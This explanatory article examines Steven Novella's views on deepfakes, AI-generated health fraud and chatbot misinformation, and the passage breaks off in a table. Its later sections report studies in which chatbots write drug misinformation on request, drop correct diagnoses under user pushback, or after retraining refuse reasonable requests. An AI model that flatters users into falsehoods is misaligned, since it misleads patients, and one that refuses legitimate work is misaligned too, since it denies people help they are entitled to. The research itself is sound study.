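# Steven Novella on deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and the skeptical movement

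## Who is Steven Novella, and what has he said about AI fakes?

Steven Novella is an academic clinical neurologist at the Yale University School of Medicine and one of the best-known figures in the skeptical movement, whose members test paranormal and dubious medical claims against evidence. Since 2019 he has also written about deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. At first he worried about faked video, but by 2026 he was writing about AI-made misinformation of every kind and how much of the work of guarding against it a society can reasonably leave to individuals.

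Novella is best known for his work outside the clinic. He hosts and produces *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe*, a weekly podcast that has run since May 2005, and writes the NeuroLogica Blog, which covers neuroscience, critical thinking and science in the media. He also founded Science-Based Medicine, a blog that examines health claims, and remains its executive editor, according to Science-Based Medicine's *All posts by Steven Novella*. His publisher's biography, Hachette Book Group's *Dr. Steven Novella*, also lists him as president of the New England Skeptical Society and a fellow of the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry. In 2018 he and his podcast colleagues published a book named after the podcast, subtitled *How to Know What's Really Real in a World Increasingly Full of Fake*.

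Novella brings to the subject 30 years of teaching medical students, residents and fellows, which required him to study how clinicians think and where their thinking goes wrong. He is not a computer scientist and doesn't claim to be. He wrote, "I am not an expert and I don't know," when speculating in *LLMs Will Lie to be Helpful* (2025) about how to train better medical chatbots.

### Skepticism and faked evidence

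Scientific skepticism is both a practice and the movement that grew up around it. The practice is to ask what evidence supports a claim, and whether some known error of reasoning, perception or memory would explain it just as well. This differs from habitual disbelief. In 2016 the science journalist John Horgan opened a talk at a skeptics' conference by saying he had to bash skepticism because his audience were skeptics. Novella (2016) replied in *John Horgan is "Skeptical of Skeptics"*, "That makes you a contrarian, not a skeptic." He wrote that most ideas and movements mix good and bad, and that it takes effort to separate the two.

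In *What To Do About AI Slop* (2025), Novella recommends an everyday routine for checking claims, which he called "scientific skepticism 101". He advises readers to trace a claim to its original source and to look for evidence against it, especially when they would like it to be true. He also advises them not to depend on one outlet or let somebody else choose what they see.

Novella has spoken on many of the subjects skeptics usually address. The NeuroLogica Blog's *About The Author* (2007) lists his talks and broadcasts, whose subjects include spontaneous human combustion (1997), conspiracies and hoaxes (1998), UFOs (2000), homeopathy (a public debate, 2007) and ghost hunting (2010). In October 2017 he gave a talk, "How to Survive in a Post Truth World".

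AI fakes belong in that series because they pose the same problem as UFO photographs. Somebody offers a picture as proof, and the viewer has to decide how much it proves. Skeptics learned to ask who took it, where the original is, and what else could have produced the same image. They could work through the famous cases one at a time because a good fake took some trouble to make. That approach no longer works once fakes take almost no effort. The medical side of the movement has a more direct stake, since people who sell miracle cures need endorsements and AI can supply them.

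One of the principles of skepticism Novella listed in *A Neurological Approach to Skepticism* (2008) is that people cannot trust their own memories. He wrote that eleven years before his first post on deepfakes, and his account of how fake video affects people starts from it.

### How people make deepfakes

The word "deepfake" joins "deep learning" to "fake" and dates from 2017, when a Reddit user of that name posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. The hobbyists who copied him used a neural network with an encoder and two decoders. The encoder learned to compress any picture of a face into numbers that captured pose, expression and lighting. One decoder learned to rebuild person A's face from those numbers, and the other learned to rebuild person B's. When a frame of A went through the encoder and then through B's decoder, the result was B's face with A's expression.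 This took many pictures of both people, a good graphics card and some patience, and it changed only the face in an existing video.

Newer generators need no original video. Most are diffusion models, which learn from a vast collection of captioned images and clips how to remove noise from a picture a little at a time. The model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's typed sentence, until a scene matching the sentence is left. WBUR (2025) reported that by December 2025 OpenAI's Sora 2 app let anyone with a smartphone make such videos, which ranged from a rock-climbing corgi to children carrying guns in school. In *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, the computer scientist Siwei Lyu (2026) wrote that AI-generated faces, voices and full-body performances had improved that year far beyond what even many experts had expected.

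### The posts in order

Novella published all of these on the NeuroLogica Blog except the last, which he wrote for Science-Based Medicine.

- *Teaching Media Literacy* (May 2019): Novella took up Finland's policy of teaching all its citizens to judge what they read and watch, and feared that many American politicians would rather not have voters who could do it.
- *The Challenge of Deepfakes* (July 2019): He argued that a fake video can affect viewers even when they know it is fake, and asked governments and technology companies to work together on authentication and detection.
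- *AI Snake oil* (October 2022): He warned that companies would sell pseudoscience, such as reading a job applicant's personality from a photograph, on the borrowed authority of AI.
- *Deepfake Doctor Endorsements* (July 2024): A day after the BMJ Group's *The BMJ investigates the rise of videos* (2024) drew attention to faked endorsements by celebrity doctors, he called for penalties heavy enough to ruin the people behind them.
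- *The Real Risk of AI* (July 2025): He set out his general view of the technology and named human laziness, combined with products that companies release too early, as the main danger.
- *What To Do About AI Slop* (July 2025): Fresh from a seminar with high-school students, he told readers to expect that they would soon be unable to spot AI content by its quality, and backed labels, some bans and a legal right over one's own image.
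- *LLMs Will Lie to be Helpful* (October 2025): He discussed an experiment in which chatbots wrote medical misinformation because users asked for it, and compared the fault to the cognitive biases of doctors.
- *AI May Disrupt The Internet* (April 2026): He turned to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with a gift for finding security holes in software, and called for international standards of the kind that govern nuclear weapons.
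- *The Deepfakes We Warned About Are Here* (August 2026): He reread his 2019 post, judged that it had held up pretty well, and owned up to having missed both the effect of cheap AI tools and the use of deepfakes in scams.
- *AI and Pseudoscience*, for Science-Based Medicine: He described defenders of pseudoscience who now send him chatbot output as evidence, and urged science communicators to become AI-literate.

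In May 2019 Novella hoped schools would address the problem, but by the end of July he was asking more of companies and legislators than of viewers. He has kept that emphasis since, though he still teaches the classes.

Novella's July 2019 post does not mention AI, referring instead to "convincing video manipulation". In August 2026 he noted the omission and explained that he had written the post just before the revolution in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. That explanation needs correcting, because deepfakes used AI from the beginning and take their name from deep learning. After 2019 they became cheaper and required less skill to make. Novella now thinks, rightly, that this lower barrier matters more than the added realism.

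In 2019 he also repeated a prediction from experts he had read that within a year most people would be unable to detect the best deepfakes. That seems to have been early, since according to Lyu the quality was still improving rapidly in 2025.

### His view of AI in general

In *The Real Risk of AI*, Novella places himself "somewhat in the middle" between hype and dismissal. He disagrees with some fellow skeptics, whom he doesn't name, who hold that current AI is all hype and nothing new. Others in the movement are also suspicious of hype. Two months later, the British magazine The Skeptic published *Evaluating the ethics of AI requires seeing through the never-ending hype* (2025). Novella thinks current AI has substance despite the hype, because researchers using these systems were finishing in hours or days what had taken them weeks or months.

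In *AI Snake oil*, Novella called himself "a big fan of AI technology" and said, as he has ever since, that AI is a powerful tool and that what matters is how people use it. By July 2025 he had added that the tool was "flawed and limited".

Novella based his criticism of these flaws on one public case and two experiences of his own. A report from Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s health commission had cited studies that don't exist, and Novella thought it overwhelmingly likely that someone had used AI without checking the results. Artwork he bought for a game he runs turned out to be AI-generated and useless. Moving his work phone number to a personal account should have taken 20 minutes but took ten days, and insiders later told him that a hastily introduced AI system was the likely cause. The phone example is an anecdote with an unconfirmed cause, but the general concern doesn't depend on it. If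 a company installs AI before testing it and training its staff, its technicians may be unable to see what has gone wrong or override it. Novella would prefer that companies introduce AI slowly, stress-test it first and keep experts in control.

I would put less weight on

 the formula itself. Novella wrote that the outcome of AI "depends entirely on how it is used", and "entirely" is too strong for the faults he describes. A chatbot can invent a reference that no user asked it to invent. In another post on the NeuroLogica Blog he separates hallucination, in which a model picks up a pattern that isn't there, from cases in which models "deliberately lie", with the caution that words such as "thinking" are metaphors here. And in *LLMs Will Lie to be Helpful* he concluded that nobody can know all the "quirky priorities" a model may have. A hammer has no priorities. Use matters, but so does whatever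 the developers' training put into the system, and Novella's later posts allow for this better than his formula does.

Some of the limits he listed in July 2025 did not last. He called AI's creative output "still mostly derivative dreck", referring to art and writing, where quality is partly a matter of taste. As a general claim about what AI can originate, the remark was wrong about mathematics within about a year. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described First Proof, a February challenge that gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded that by 1 August OpenAI had used an unreleased model to make advances on ten problems, for less than $2,000 each. The main results on these problems had not changed for at least a decade, so the model had no existing answers to derive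 its advances from.

The word "limited" has also become less accurate, and Novella himself has changed his tone. Nine months after complaining of half-baked work, he worried in *AI May Disrupt The Internet* about AI's competence. He described a model so good at breaking software that Anthropic gave a consortium of 40 companies early access so they could repair their code before similar models spread.

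Novella still complains that AI models fabricate information, though there are signs that the problem can be partly fixed. In an experiment he discussed in October 2025, researchers eliminated most of the failures by changing the models' instructions. For Science-Based Medicine, Novella asked ChatGPT his own questions about homeopathy and largely agreed with its answers.

In a post in late July 2025, Novella listed six-fingered hands and faulty lettering as signs of a fake picture, and "blandly competent" prose as a sign of AI-generated text. He added that any such list would quickly become obsolete, and for still images it now has. Hany Farid, whose laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, shows people equal numbers of real and fake pictures, told Science Friday that they do no better than chance at telling them apart. Novella's fallback, given in the same post, is to treat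 every picture and video as suspect until someone has verified it independently.

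## What does he think fake video does to memory, trust and evidence?

In a July 2019 post on the NeuroLogica Blog, Novella argued that distrusting video would not protect people from deepfakes, because a viewer can know a video is fake and still think worse of the person in it afterward. Most of the reports he had read about deepfakes that year predicted that people would stop trusting video, as they had already stopped trusting photographs.

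### The memory argument

Novella argues that a video of a famous person committing a horrible crime may affect viewers emotionally even if they know that such videos can be faked, or have heard that this one is. The images become part of what they subconsciously remember about that person. People also remember a claim better than they remember where they heard it, which psychologists call source amnesia, or whether it was true, which Novella calls truth-status amnesia. A forensic report on the video comes later and is far less vivid than the crime, so viewers are likely to forget the report and still remember the crime.

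If the argument is right, a fake should influence people immediately, even while they know it is fake, and the correction should fade sooner than the fake. Researchers have tested the immediate effect with deepfakes, but the evidence on fading comes mostly from written news and myths.

*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* describes the usual procedure. People read true and false headlines, then read corrections of the false ones, and researchers later ask what they remember and believe. The results fit Novella's account fairly well. In *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy*, people who recalled a false detail in place of the true one believed it less if they also remembered the correction. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* cites earlier work in which belief in myths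 rose again after a correction, more so after a long delay than a short one and in older adults than in younger ones.

Truth-status amnesia isn't inevitable, though. *Debriefing works* reports that researchers who had shown people fake news successfully retracted it afterwards, and notes that many people still remember an event after they stop believing it happened. Somebody could remember a fake video for years and remember just as well that it was fake. Novella's argument depends on people remembering the video after they forget it was fake, and experiments with headlines can't show whether vivid video makes that more likely.

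### Deepfakes with a warning attached

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested the immediate effect in three experiments. In the first, 175 Americans read about a fictional local official named John Carter. Seventy-five of them then read a warning that a video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake" before watching it. In the one-minute deepfake, Carter seemed to admit on hidden camera in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The other 100 saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

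The warned viewers averaged 0.87, while people who never heard the confession averaged −0.40. The gap is nearly one standard deviation (d = 0.96), which psychologists count as large. If the warned viewers had ignored the fake entirely, the two averages should have been similar. The 52 warned viewers who said they thought the video was a deepfake also averaged 0.87.

The gap was smaller in the second experiment, which had 275 participants (d = 0.60). The warning helped a good deal, since people who saw the same fake averaged 2.14 without it and 0.62 with it. In the third, 223 people in Britain watched a vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Among those who saw the fake version, 56% of the people who were warned still believed the confession, compared with 87.5% of those who weren't.

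Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two larger experiments with 1,250 people each, using a video of an AI-generated witness who accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning lowered the ratings of guilt, explaining roughly 13% of the variation in one experiment and 6% in the other once other factors were set aside (partial eta squared of 0.126 and 0.060). Warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had fraud convictions, but the warning and the convictions together cut the fake's effect only by about half.

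Novella was right that knowing a video is fake isn't enough, but he may have been wrong about why. The participants answered within minutes, before they had time to forget the warning. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who learn an accusation is false, but not who caused the crash, keep blaming the accused because they have no one else to name. If so, a correction that explains what really happened should work better than a label. They also note that corrections often eliminate the effect of false accusations on people's general impression of the accused, which is where Novella expected lasting damage.

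Both studies used invented people, which may inflate the effect. A voter who has followed a senator for twenty years has much more information for judging a fake of that senator. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they were asked to judge. The warning in the hit-and-run experiments said only that the content was "likely to be false", so a reasonable person could still suspect it was true. Neither team questioned participants again a month later, when Novella's two kinds of amnesia would matter most.

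### The liar's dividend

Novella credits part of his argument to a conversation with George Hrab, a musician and skeptical podcaster. Hrab pointed out that people will mistake fake videos for real ones and also dismiss real videos as fakes. Novella concluded that everyone could then believe or reject any video according to their "tribal affiliation".

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a liar gains when people can dismiss real recordings as fake, and discussed it in a 2019 article in the *California Law Review*. A liar can benefit without making a fake, as long as the audience knows that fakes exist.

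Both things have happened. WBUR reported that Fox News at first covered some Sora-made videos about food stamps as if they were real. In August 2024 Donald Trump, then a candidate, claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at Detroit's airport, although thousands of people had been there and news organizations had filmed them. In September 2025 he said that a video of a bag falling from a White House window was probably AI, after his own press office had treated it as genuine. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

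Clark and Lewandowsky tested how well such a denial might work by showing some people a real video with a false warning. The percentages below show the share of viewers who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | "Deepfakes exist" | "This is a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, fake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
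| Influencer, fake | 87.5% | – | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real | 83.3% | – | 78.9% |

The false label lowered belief in the official's real confession by 24 points but made no clear difference to belief in the influencer's. The middle column comes closest to Novella's 2019 claim that the mere existence of good deepfakes would cause uncertainty. A bare reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt rating for the real video from 2.18 to 1.49, but it didn't make viewers any more likely to call the video a fake. Each of the official's groups had only about 40 people, so these figures are rough.

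Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno had tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a scandal misinformation, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. The excuse raised support for the politician when people read about the scandal, but it mostly failed when they saw video of it. The researchers ran the surveys before anyone could make a convincing clip by typing a sentence. If Novella is right, the excuse should now work better against video.

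### Can people still tell?

By July 2025 Novella was advising people to assume that they couldn't tell fakes from the real thing. He was right about still pictures, since Farid's subjects do no better than chance. In a January 2026 interview with Science Friday, Farid said that cloned voices were nearly as hard to detect, and fake video only a little easier. Listeners did better in older research cited by Spearing and colleagues, detecting fake speech in a standard accent with about 70% accuracy. In Spearing and colleagues' own study, British participants were less suspicious of the fake witness when she had an Indian accent than when she had a British one, perhaps because faults are easier to hear in a familiar accent.

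In a 2023 video experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people watched four real videos and one deepfake. Without a warning, they were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who had watched only real videos. When the researchers warned them that at least one was fake, 21.6% picked out only the deepfake; a random choice of one video would be right 20% of the time. Nearly half selected more than one video, so the warning also cast suspicion on real ones, much as Hrab had feared.

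Many viewers still judge whether a video is fake by what they see in it. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, 30 of the people who saw the fake with a warning judged it to be a deepfake. Twenty-four of them pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only six mentioned the warning. As these defects disappear, people who rely on them rather than on warnings will find it harder to recognize a fake.

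### How much is a video worth?

Novella concluded in his July 2025 post on the NeuroLogica Blog that "a picture or video is no longer evidence of anything." But he recognized that treating every picture as suspect also makes real evidence easy to deny, "at least for a news cycle".

Taken literally, the first sentence is too strong. A video is evidence for an event if it is more likely to turn up when the event happened than when it didn't, and a calculation shows how much easily made fakes change that. The figures here are illustrative, since Novella gives none.

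Say there is a 1% chance, before any video appears, that a certain mayor took a bribe. If he did, the probability that a video of it surfaces is 0.5. If he didn't, and faking is hard, the probability is 0.001. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that he took the bribe, once a video has appeared:

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%

Now make faking easy, so that an innocent mayor has a 0.1 probability of turning up in such a video:

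(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 5%

A video that used to make the bribe very likely now raises the chance of it only from 1% to 5%. The video is still evidence, and would stop being evidence only if innocent mayors appeared in bribery videos as often as guilty ones.

A second video of equal weight, from a stranger's phone, raises the probability from 5% to about 20%, and a third raises it to about 56%. The recordings have to be independent, however, because one person with a generator can make three camera angles as easily as one. A reliable source can have a larger effect. If a news agency's own reporter shot the video, and the agency almost never publishes fakes, the 0.1 falls back towards 0.001 and the probability rises towards 83%. The arithmetic therefore supports Novella's advice to verify independently more than his claim that video is evidence of nothing.

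The chance that a video is fake also depends on its subject. Hardly anyone fakes a video of a pothole, but fraudsters make many fake videos of celebrity doctors praising supplements, so judging all video by one rule would ignore useful information. A fake image can also show something true, though it doesn't prove it. Science Friday reported that fake AI images of Nicolás Maduro in custody circulated online after American forces captured him.

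### UFO photographs and AI video

Skeptics have long experience with photographs that are weak evidence. In 1950 a farmer named Paul Trent took two photographs of a disc in the sky near McMinnville, Oregon, and people argued over them for decades. The skeptics Philip Klass and Robert Sheaffer used the shadows on a garage to argue that Trent had taken them in the morning, not in the evening as he said. Others looked at the overhead wires, from which a small model could have hung. All of them could assume that a camera had photographed something at some place and time, and the skeptic's job was to work out what it was.

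With an AI video, there may be no scene to reconstruct and no wire to find. An investigator who answers "it's AI" has named a cause that could have produced any video. By skeptics' own standards that is a poor explanation because nothing could count against it, which is also why they object when a believer says aliens can disguise their craft as balloons. Anyone who calls a video fake ought to offer specific evidence, such as an earlier version of the clip or a witness who was there and saw nothing.

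Evan Bernstein, one of the hosts of Novella's podcast, The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe, described a small case of this kind in *Skeptics Guide #1072* (2026). That January, people in St. Louis reported vervet monkeys loose near a park. Within days, others were posting AI pictures of monkeys around town, some of them drinking coffee, and officials were getting more and more calls. The health department said that a police officer had confirmed a sighting, but the police denied it. The police then traced their involvement to a call from a postal worker, who was passing on a colleague's account. By the time of the recording, nobody could verify that there had been any monkeys.

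Investigators made more progress by tracing the chain of witnesses than they would have by studying the pictures. A UFO investigator in 1950 would have used the same method but had fewer calls to handle.

### Does it threaten democracy?

In 2019 Novella worried about the damage a single deepfake could do. He wrote that one could in theory send the stock market tumbling, swing an election or ruin a career long before forensic analysts had finished examining it. By July 2025 he was more worried about quantity. He pictured the reliable information that self-government requires buried under orders of magnitude more misinformation. Sorting the real from the fake would become too much work, so people would give up and believe what feels good, which would make them easy to control. He called it a "reasonable and open question" whether a modern democracy can survive that.

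Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had already argued against this kind of fear in 2023, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They wrote that more misinformation doesn't mean people will consume more of it, because those who want it can already find plenty and most people see little. They also argued that better quality adds little when crude fakes and old footage with a new caption already work, and they thought there was little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes them much more persuasive.

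The same dispute came up that autumn on The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe, in *SGU Episode 963* (2023). Co-host Cara Santa Maria asked whether there was a moral panic over misinformation, and suggested that misinformation might mostly attract people who already agree with it. Novella allowed that the effect might be smaller than people think, but said that a shift of even 5% or 10% is a lot in a closely divided country. He also said that the roughly one-third of Americans who believed the 2020 election was stolen would not think so without a "propaganda machine".

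That is a good argument that propaganda works, but a weak one for worrying about deepfakes in particular, since the stolen-election story spread without them. The 5% or 10% figure was also supposed rather than measured.

A later segment, in *SGU Episode 1034* (2025) of The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe, supports the other side more than it may seem to. Santa Maria described a study of 989 Russian military bloggers, whose manipulated images increased by 5,000% in the two weeks before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Their posts increased by 9,000%, so the manipulated images grew more slowly than their output as a whole. Bernstein added that a popular method was to pass off footage of older incidents as current, which needs no AI. Novella said little about the fakes and talked mainly about AI surveillance.

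Research published in 2025 was also fairly reassuring. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found political deepfakes about as credible as the same false scandal in text or audio, which counts against Novella's view that video is especially convincing. Simon and Altay reviewed the 2024 elections and found no sign that AI fakes had decided them.

But both studies came before Sora 2 let people make realistic videos on ordinary phones that autumn. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, got Sora to make videos of provably false claims in 80% of its tests, according to RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025). That result shows how easily people can make such videos, but it doesn't measure how many viewers believe them. The Fox News mistake is harder for Simon, Altay and Mercier to explain away, because a national news channel showed misinformation to viewers who hadn't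 gone looking for it.

On this evidence, Novella's fear for democracy is plausible but unproven. The experiments show that a fake can change what people believe about one accusation, at least when they know nothing else about the accused. No one has shown that fakes have changed an election, but that would be hard to show because a shift of one or two points can decide a close race and is smaller than the error in most polls.

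## How does AI serve fraud and pseudoscience, on his account?

Novella has written about the commercial side of AI misinformation since 2022. A fake that persuades one viewer in a thousand is unlikely to change an election, but it can earn a pill seller good money. His posts describe swindlers who use a doctor's face, companies that sell worthless tests as AI, believers who get a chatbot to argue their case, and people who publish whatever the software gives them. The motive is usually clearer than in politics because so many of these fakes end with a link to a shop.

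### Doctors' faces

In July 2024 Novella wrote on the NeuroLogica Blog about an entirely fake video in which Hilary Jones, a British GP and television doctor, seemed to recommend a remedy for high blood pressure. Novella noticed that the fake Jones referred only to "this product", so the makers could attach the clip to any product.

That is a little too broad. *Doctors increasingly 'deepfaked' on social media, investigation finds* (Wilkinson, 2024) describes what seems to be the same clip. In it, Jones and the presenter Lorraine Kelly appear to discuss a "natural" product said to normalise blood pressure in eight cases out of ten. A seller could reuse the clip for any blood-pressure pill, but not for a baldness cure.

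Novella's source was a piece of journalism by Chris Stokel-Walker in The BMJ. Novella called it a "study" that "documents the scale of this fraud", but the BMJ Group labelled it "Feature; Opinion" and said that nobody outside the journal had peer reviewed it. John Cormack, a retired doctor in Essex, helped Stokel-Walker get a sense of the scale, but the press release gives no number of videos. Jones said there had been a significant increase. He employs someone to look for fakes of him, and said that those they get removed reappear the next day under another name.

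According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, the security company Bitdefender found more than 1,000 deepfake health videos on Meta's platforms between March and May 2024, promoting more than 40 supplements. That is roughly 25 videos per product, so sellers evidently did not rely on one all-purpose clip.

Novella also called this use of deepfakes "entirely predictable", though his own 2019 post had missed it.

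The fake Jones used a face that British viewers knew, and Stokel-Walker thought such videos were persuasive because the face was familiar. By 2025 scammers had found that they could also use people viewers didn't know. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) describes the case of David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, who learned from a colleague's email that he was appearing on TikTok. Somebody had altered footage of him speaking at a conference about the north-south health divide so that he seemed to talk about "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause in which a woman who gets too hot at night sticks one leg out of bed. The fake professor then recommended a probiotic.

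The video drew more than 365,000 views. If, hypothetically, one view in a thousand had led to a £30 sale, it would have brought in about £11,000. The wife of one of Taylor-Robinson's friends almost believed the video until their daughter told her it was obviously fake. TikTok first told the university that it had found no violation, then restricted the videos. It banned the account only after Full Fact wrote to it, about six weeks after the colleague's email. TikTok blamed a moderation error.

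The links led to Wellness Nest, an American supplements company that pays people who send it customers. Wellness Nest told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it, and says it has never used AI-generated content. Full Fact also found a blog explaining how to earn money from the company by making deepfakes and how to get past the platforms' detection. It couldn't establish whether any of the links had earned anyone a commission, so it is unclear who would face Novella's heavy penalties.

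Others added a number when they retold this investigation, too. Narang (2026), in *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk*, wrote that Full Fact had found hundreds of deepfakes, but Full Fact's article gives no total.

In 2024 Novella distinguished ordinary TikTok content, which people design to hold attention, from fake doctors, whose makers want to defraud the viewer. That distinction has since blurred. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) describes 18 English-language TikTok accounts that its staff found in a few hours. Some impersonated real doctors, such as the orthopaedic surgeon Paul Zalzal, and two videos from one account drew more than 14 million views. Most of the accounts weren't openly selling anything. Science Feedback suspects that the owners were building an audience to collect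 TikTok's payments to popular creators or to sell the account, which a buyer could then use for scams.

It is much less clear how many people these videos harm. In *Help stop the deepfake doctors putting patients’ lives at risk*, Cormack warned that they tell people with diabetes or high blood pressure to stop their prescribed drugs, claiming that a permanent cure exists. But he was still asking other GPs for cases of patients who had come to harm. The deaths he described followed advice from a living healer, not a deepfake, to give up insulin. Bitdefender reports that one viewer stopped taking prescribed medication after watching a fake of the Australian doctor Norman Swan. Novella says online fraud cost Americans over $10 billion in 2023, but that figure covers every kind of online fraud.

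People who explain science in public are useful targets for deepfakes, as the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson demonstrated by having himself faked. *Neil deGrasse Tyson shows how AI can be used to mislead* (Good, 2025) describes an episode of Tyson's programme StarTalk that opened with him apparently concluding, from old NASA footage, that the Earth might be flat. The real Tyson then pulled back the phone that was playing the clip. Tyson estimates that other people's fakes of him typically misrepresent his science by about 15%. Those are probably more dangerous than the flat-Earth version, which is easier to recognise as fake. One of these subtler fakes impressed the actor Terry Crews, who texted Tyson about it. The StarTalk demonstration also made one viewer suspect that the real Tyson in the second part was a deepfake.

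### Old pseudoscience, new software

Sellers can borrow authority from a technology as well as from a person. In *AI Snake oil*, on the NeuroLogica Blog, Novella argued that AI is a black box to most people, so they may trust it like magic. His main example was software that assesses job applicants, which the BBC had reported on. He wrote that reading personality from a photograph is still pseudoscience when AI does it, and he made the same argument about handwriting.

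A company building the handwriting product might collect several thousand samples and label each one with a trait, such as "conscientious" or "careless". If the labels come from graphologists, who claim to read character from handwriting, the model learns to predict what a graphologist would say. If it agreed with them 95% of the time, the company could advertise 95% accuracy, even though the model had learned nothing about how the applicants behave.

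Novella treats bias as a separate fault that better AI might reduce. Hiring software can preserve the prejudices in its training data, and the brightness of a photograph can distort its results. Developers can train a model to ignore brightness, but not to find a connection that doesn't exist.

He overstates this when he calls handwriting analysis "inherently" pseudoscience. Handwriting carries some information about the writer. Neurologists, for instance, recognize small, cramped writing as a possible sign of Parkinson's disease. The pseudoscience is in the claim about personality, and only testing can show whether a claim like that is false. If a model's scores predicted how well new employees outside its training data did their jobs a year later, Novella's objection would fail. A buyer should ask the company for that test.

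In another, weaker example, Novella likened technical analysis, which forecasts share prices from past prices, to astrology. Economists have documented some predictive patterns in share prices, including momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well for some months. Novella acknowledged that he was skipping some nuance.

He also complained that the word "intelligence" encourages people to think of AI as an agent rather than a tool. Companies now sell AI agents, so this part of the post is dated, but reading character from handwriting is no more valid when an agent does it. Scott Gavura, a pharmacist who writes for Science-Based Medicine, applied the same reasoning to homeopathy, arguing that AI can't turn a belief system into a science.

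### Chatbots that agree

Defenders of homeopathy have also cited AI in support of their claims. In one case Novella described for Science-Based Medicine, Dana Ullman, a longtime advocate of homeopathy, accused the site of censoring him after its comment software flagged his comment as spam. Ullman then challenged Novella to debate ChatGPT on how "homeopathic nanodoses" can affect the body, and recommended that he prepare by reading three conversations Ullman had already had with it.

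Novella himself asked ChatGPT whether any homeopathic treatment worked better than placebo. It answered that there were isolated positive trials, but no remedy with convincing, reproducible evidence for any condition. He also asked about nanodoses, and it answered that very small numbers of molecules can have biological effects, but that most classical remedies contain none of the original substance beyond a dilution of about 12C.

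The arithmetic supports that answer. A homeopath makes a 12C remedy by diluting a substance a hundredfold twelve times, a factor of 10²⁴ in all. A mole (18 grams, in the case of water) contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. If the homeopath started with a mole of the substance, a final portion of the same size would contain, on average, 0.6 of a molecule of it.

Novella suspects that Ullman's chatbot was reflecting Ullman's own beliefs back at him. AI researchers call this tendency of a model to agree with its user sycophancy. Novella calls the user's side of it the "oracle problem", in which people treat a chatbot's answer as the last word. His suspicion is reasonable, but the two men's chatbot answers are weak evidence for it because they asked different questions. Novella asked whether there was evidence, while Ullman asked for an explanation of how nanodoses can work, which assumes that they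 do. A writer at McGill University who asked ChatGPT a neutral question about homeopathy also got a scientific answer. Ullman also misled himself without a chatbot when he sent Novella a favourable passage from a 2014 review of homeopathy trials and left out the review's warning about the "low or unclear overall quality of the evidence".

In *LLMs Will Lie to be Helpful*, Novella discussed a better test, which Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported in *When helpfulness backfires*. They took 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, and asked five models to write something that made sense only if the two names meant different drugs. For example, a request might be to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. Earlier work had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly, so ignorance could not explain why a model would comply.

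GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied all 50 times. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, complied 47 times. The larger Llama 3 70B complied 29 times (58%) and refused 21 times (42%). Novella mistook the refusal rate for the compliance rate when he wrote on the NeuroLogica Blog that Llama's rate of misinformation was "around 42%".

Chen and colleagues then told the models that they were allowed to refuse, which raised GPT-4's refusals from none to 32 out of 50. When they also reminded the models to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 times, and GPT-4o mini refused 31 times. Novella's summary, that such instructions cut the misinformation to around 6%, is true of the two strongest GPT models but not of all five models.

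Extra training worked even better. After training on 300 examples of illogical requests with clear refusals, GPT-4o mini refused all 100 false requests about cancer drugs that weren't in its training, up from 12. Novella reported this improvement but not that the retrained models also turned down some reasonable requests. When the researchers gave them 20 such requests, GPT-4o mini fulfilled 15 and Llama 3 8B only 12. Chen and colleagues consider that a successful balance, but a pharmacist using the software might find that many refusals unacceptable.

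Those models are now old. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, tested ten models, including several newer ones, in conversations closer to Ullman's. Each model diagnosed 897 clinical cases and answered 1,000 research questions with yes, no or maybe. A simulated user then objected four times, starting with mild confusion and ending with open doubt about the AI. The table shows how often four of the models still gave their first answer after the fourth objection.

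| Model | Diagnosis | Yes, no or maybe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 49.7% |
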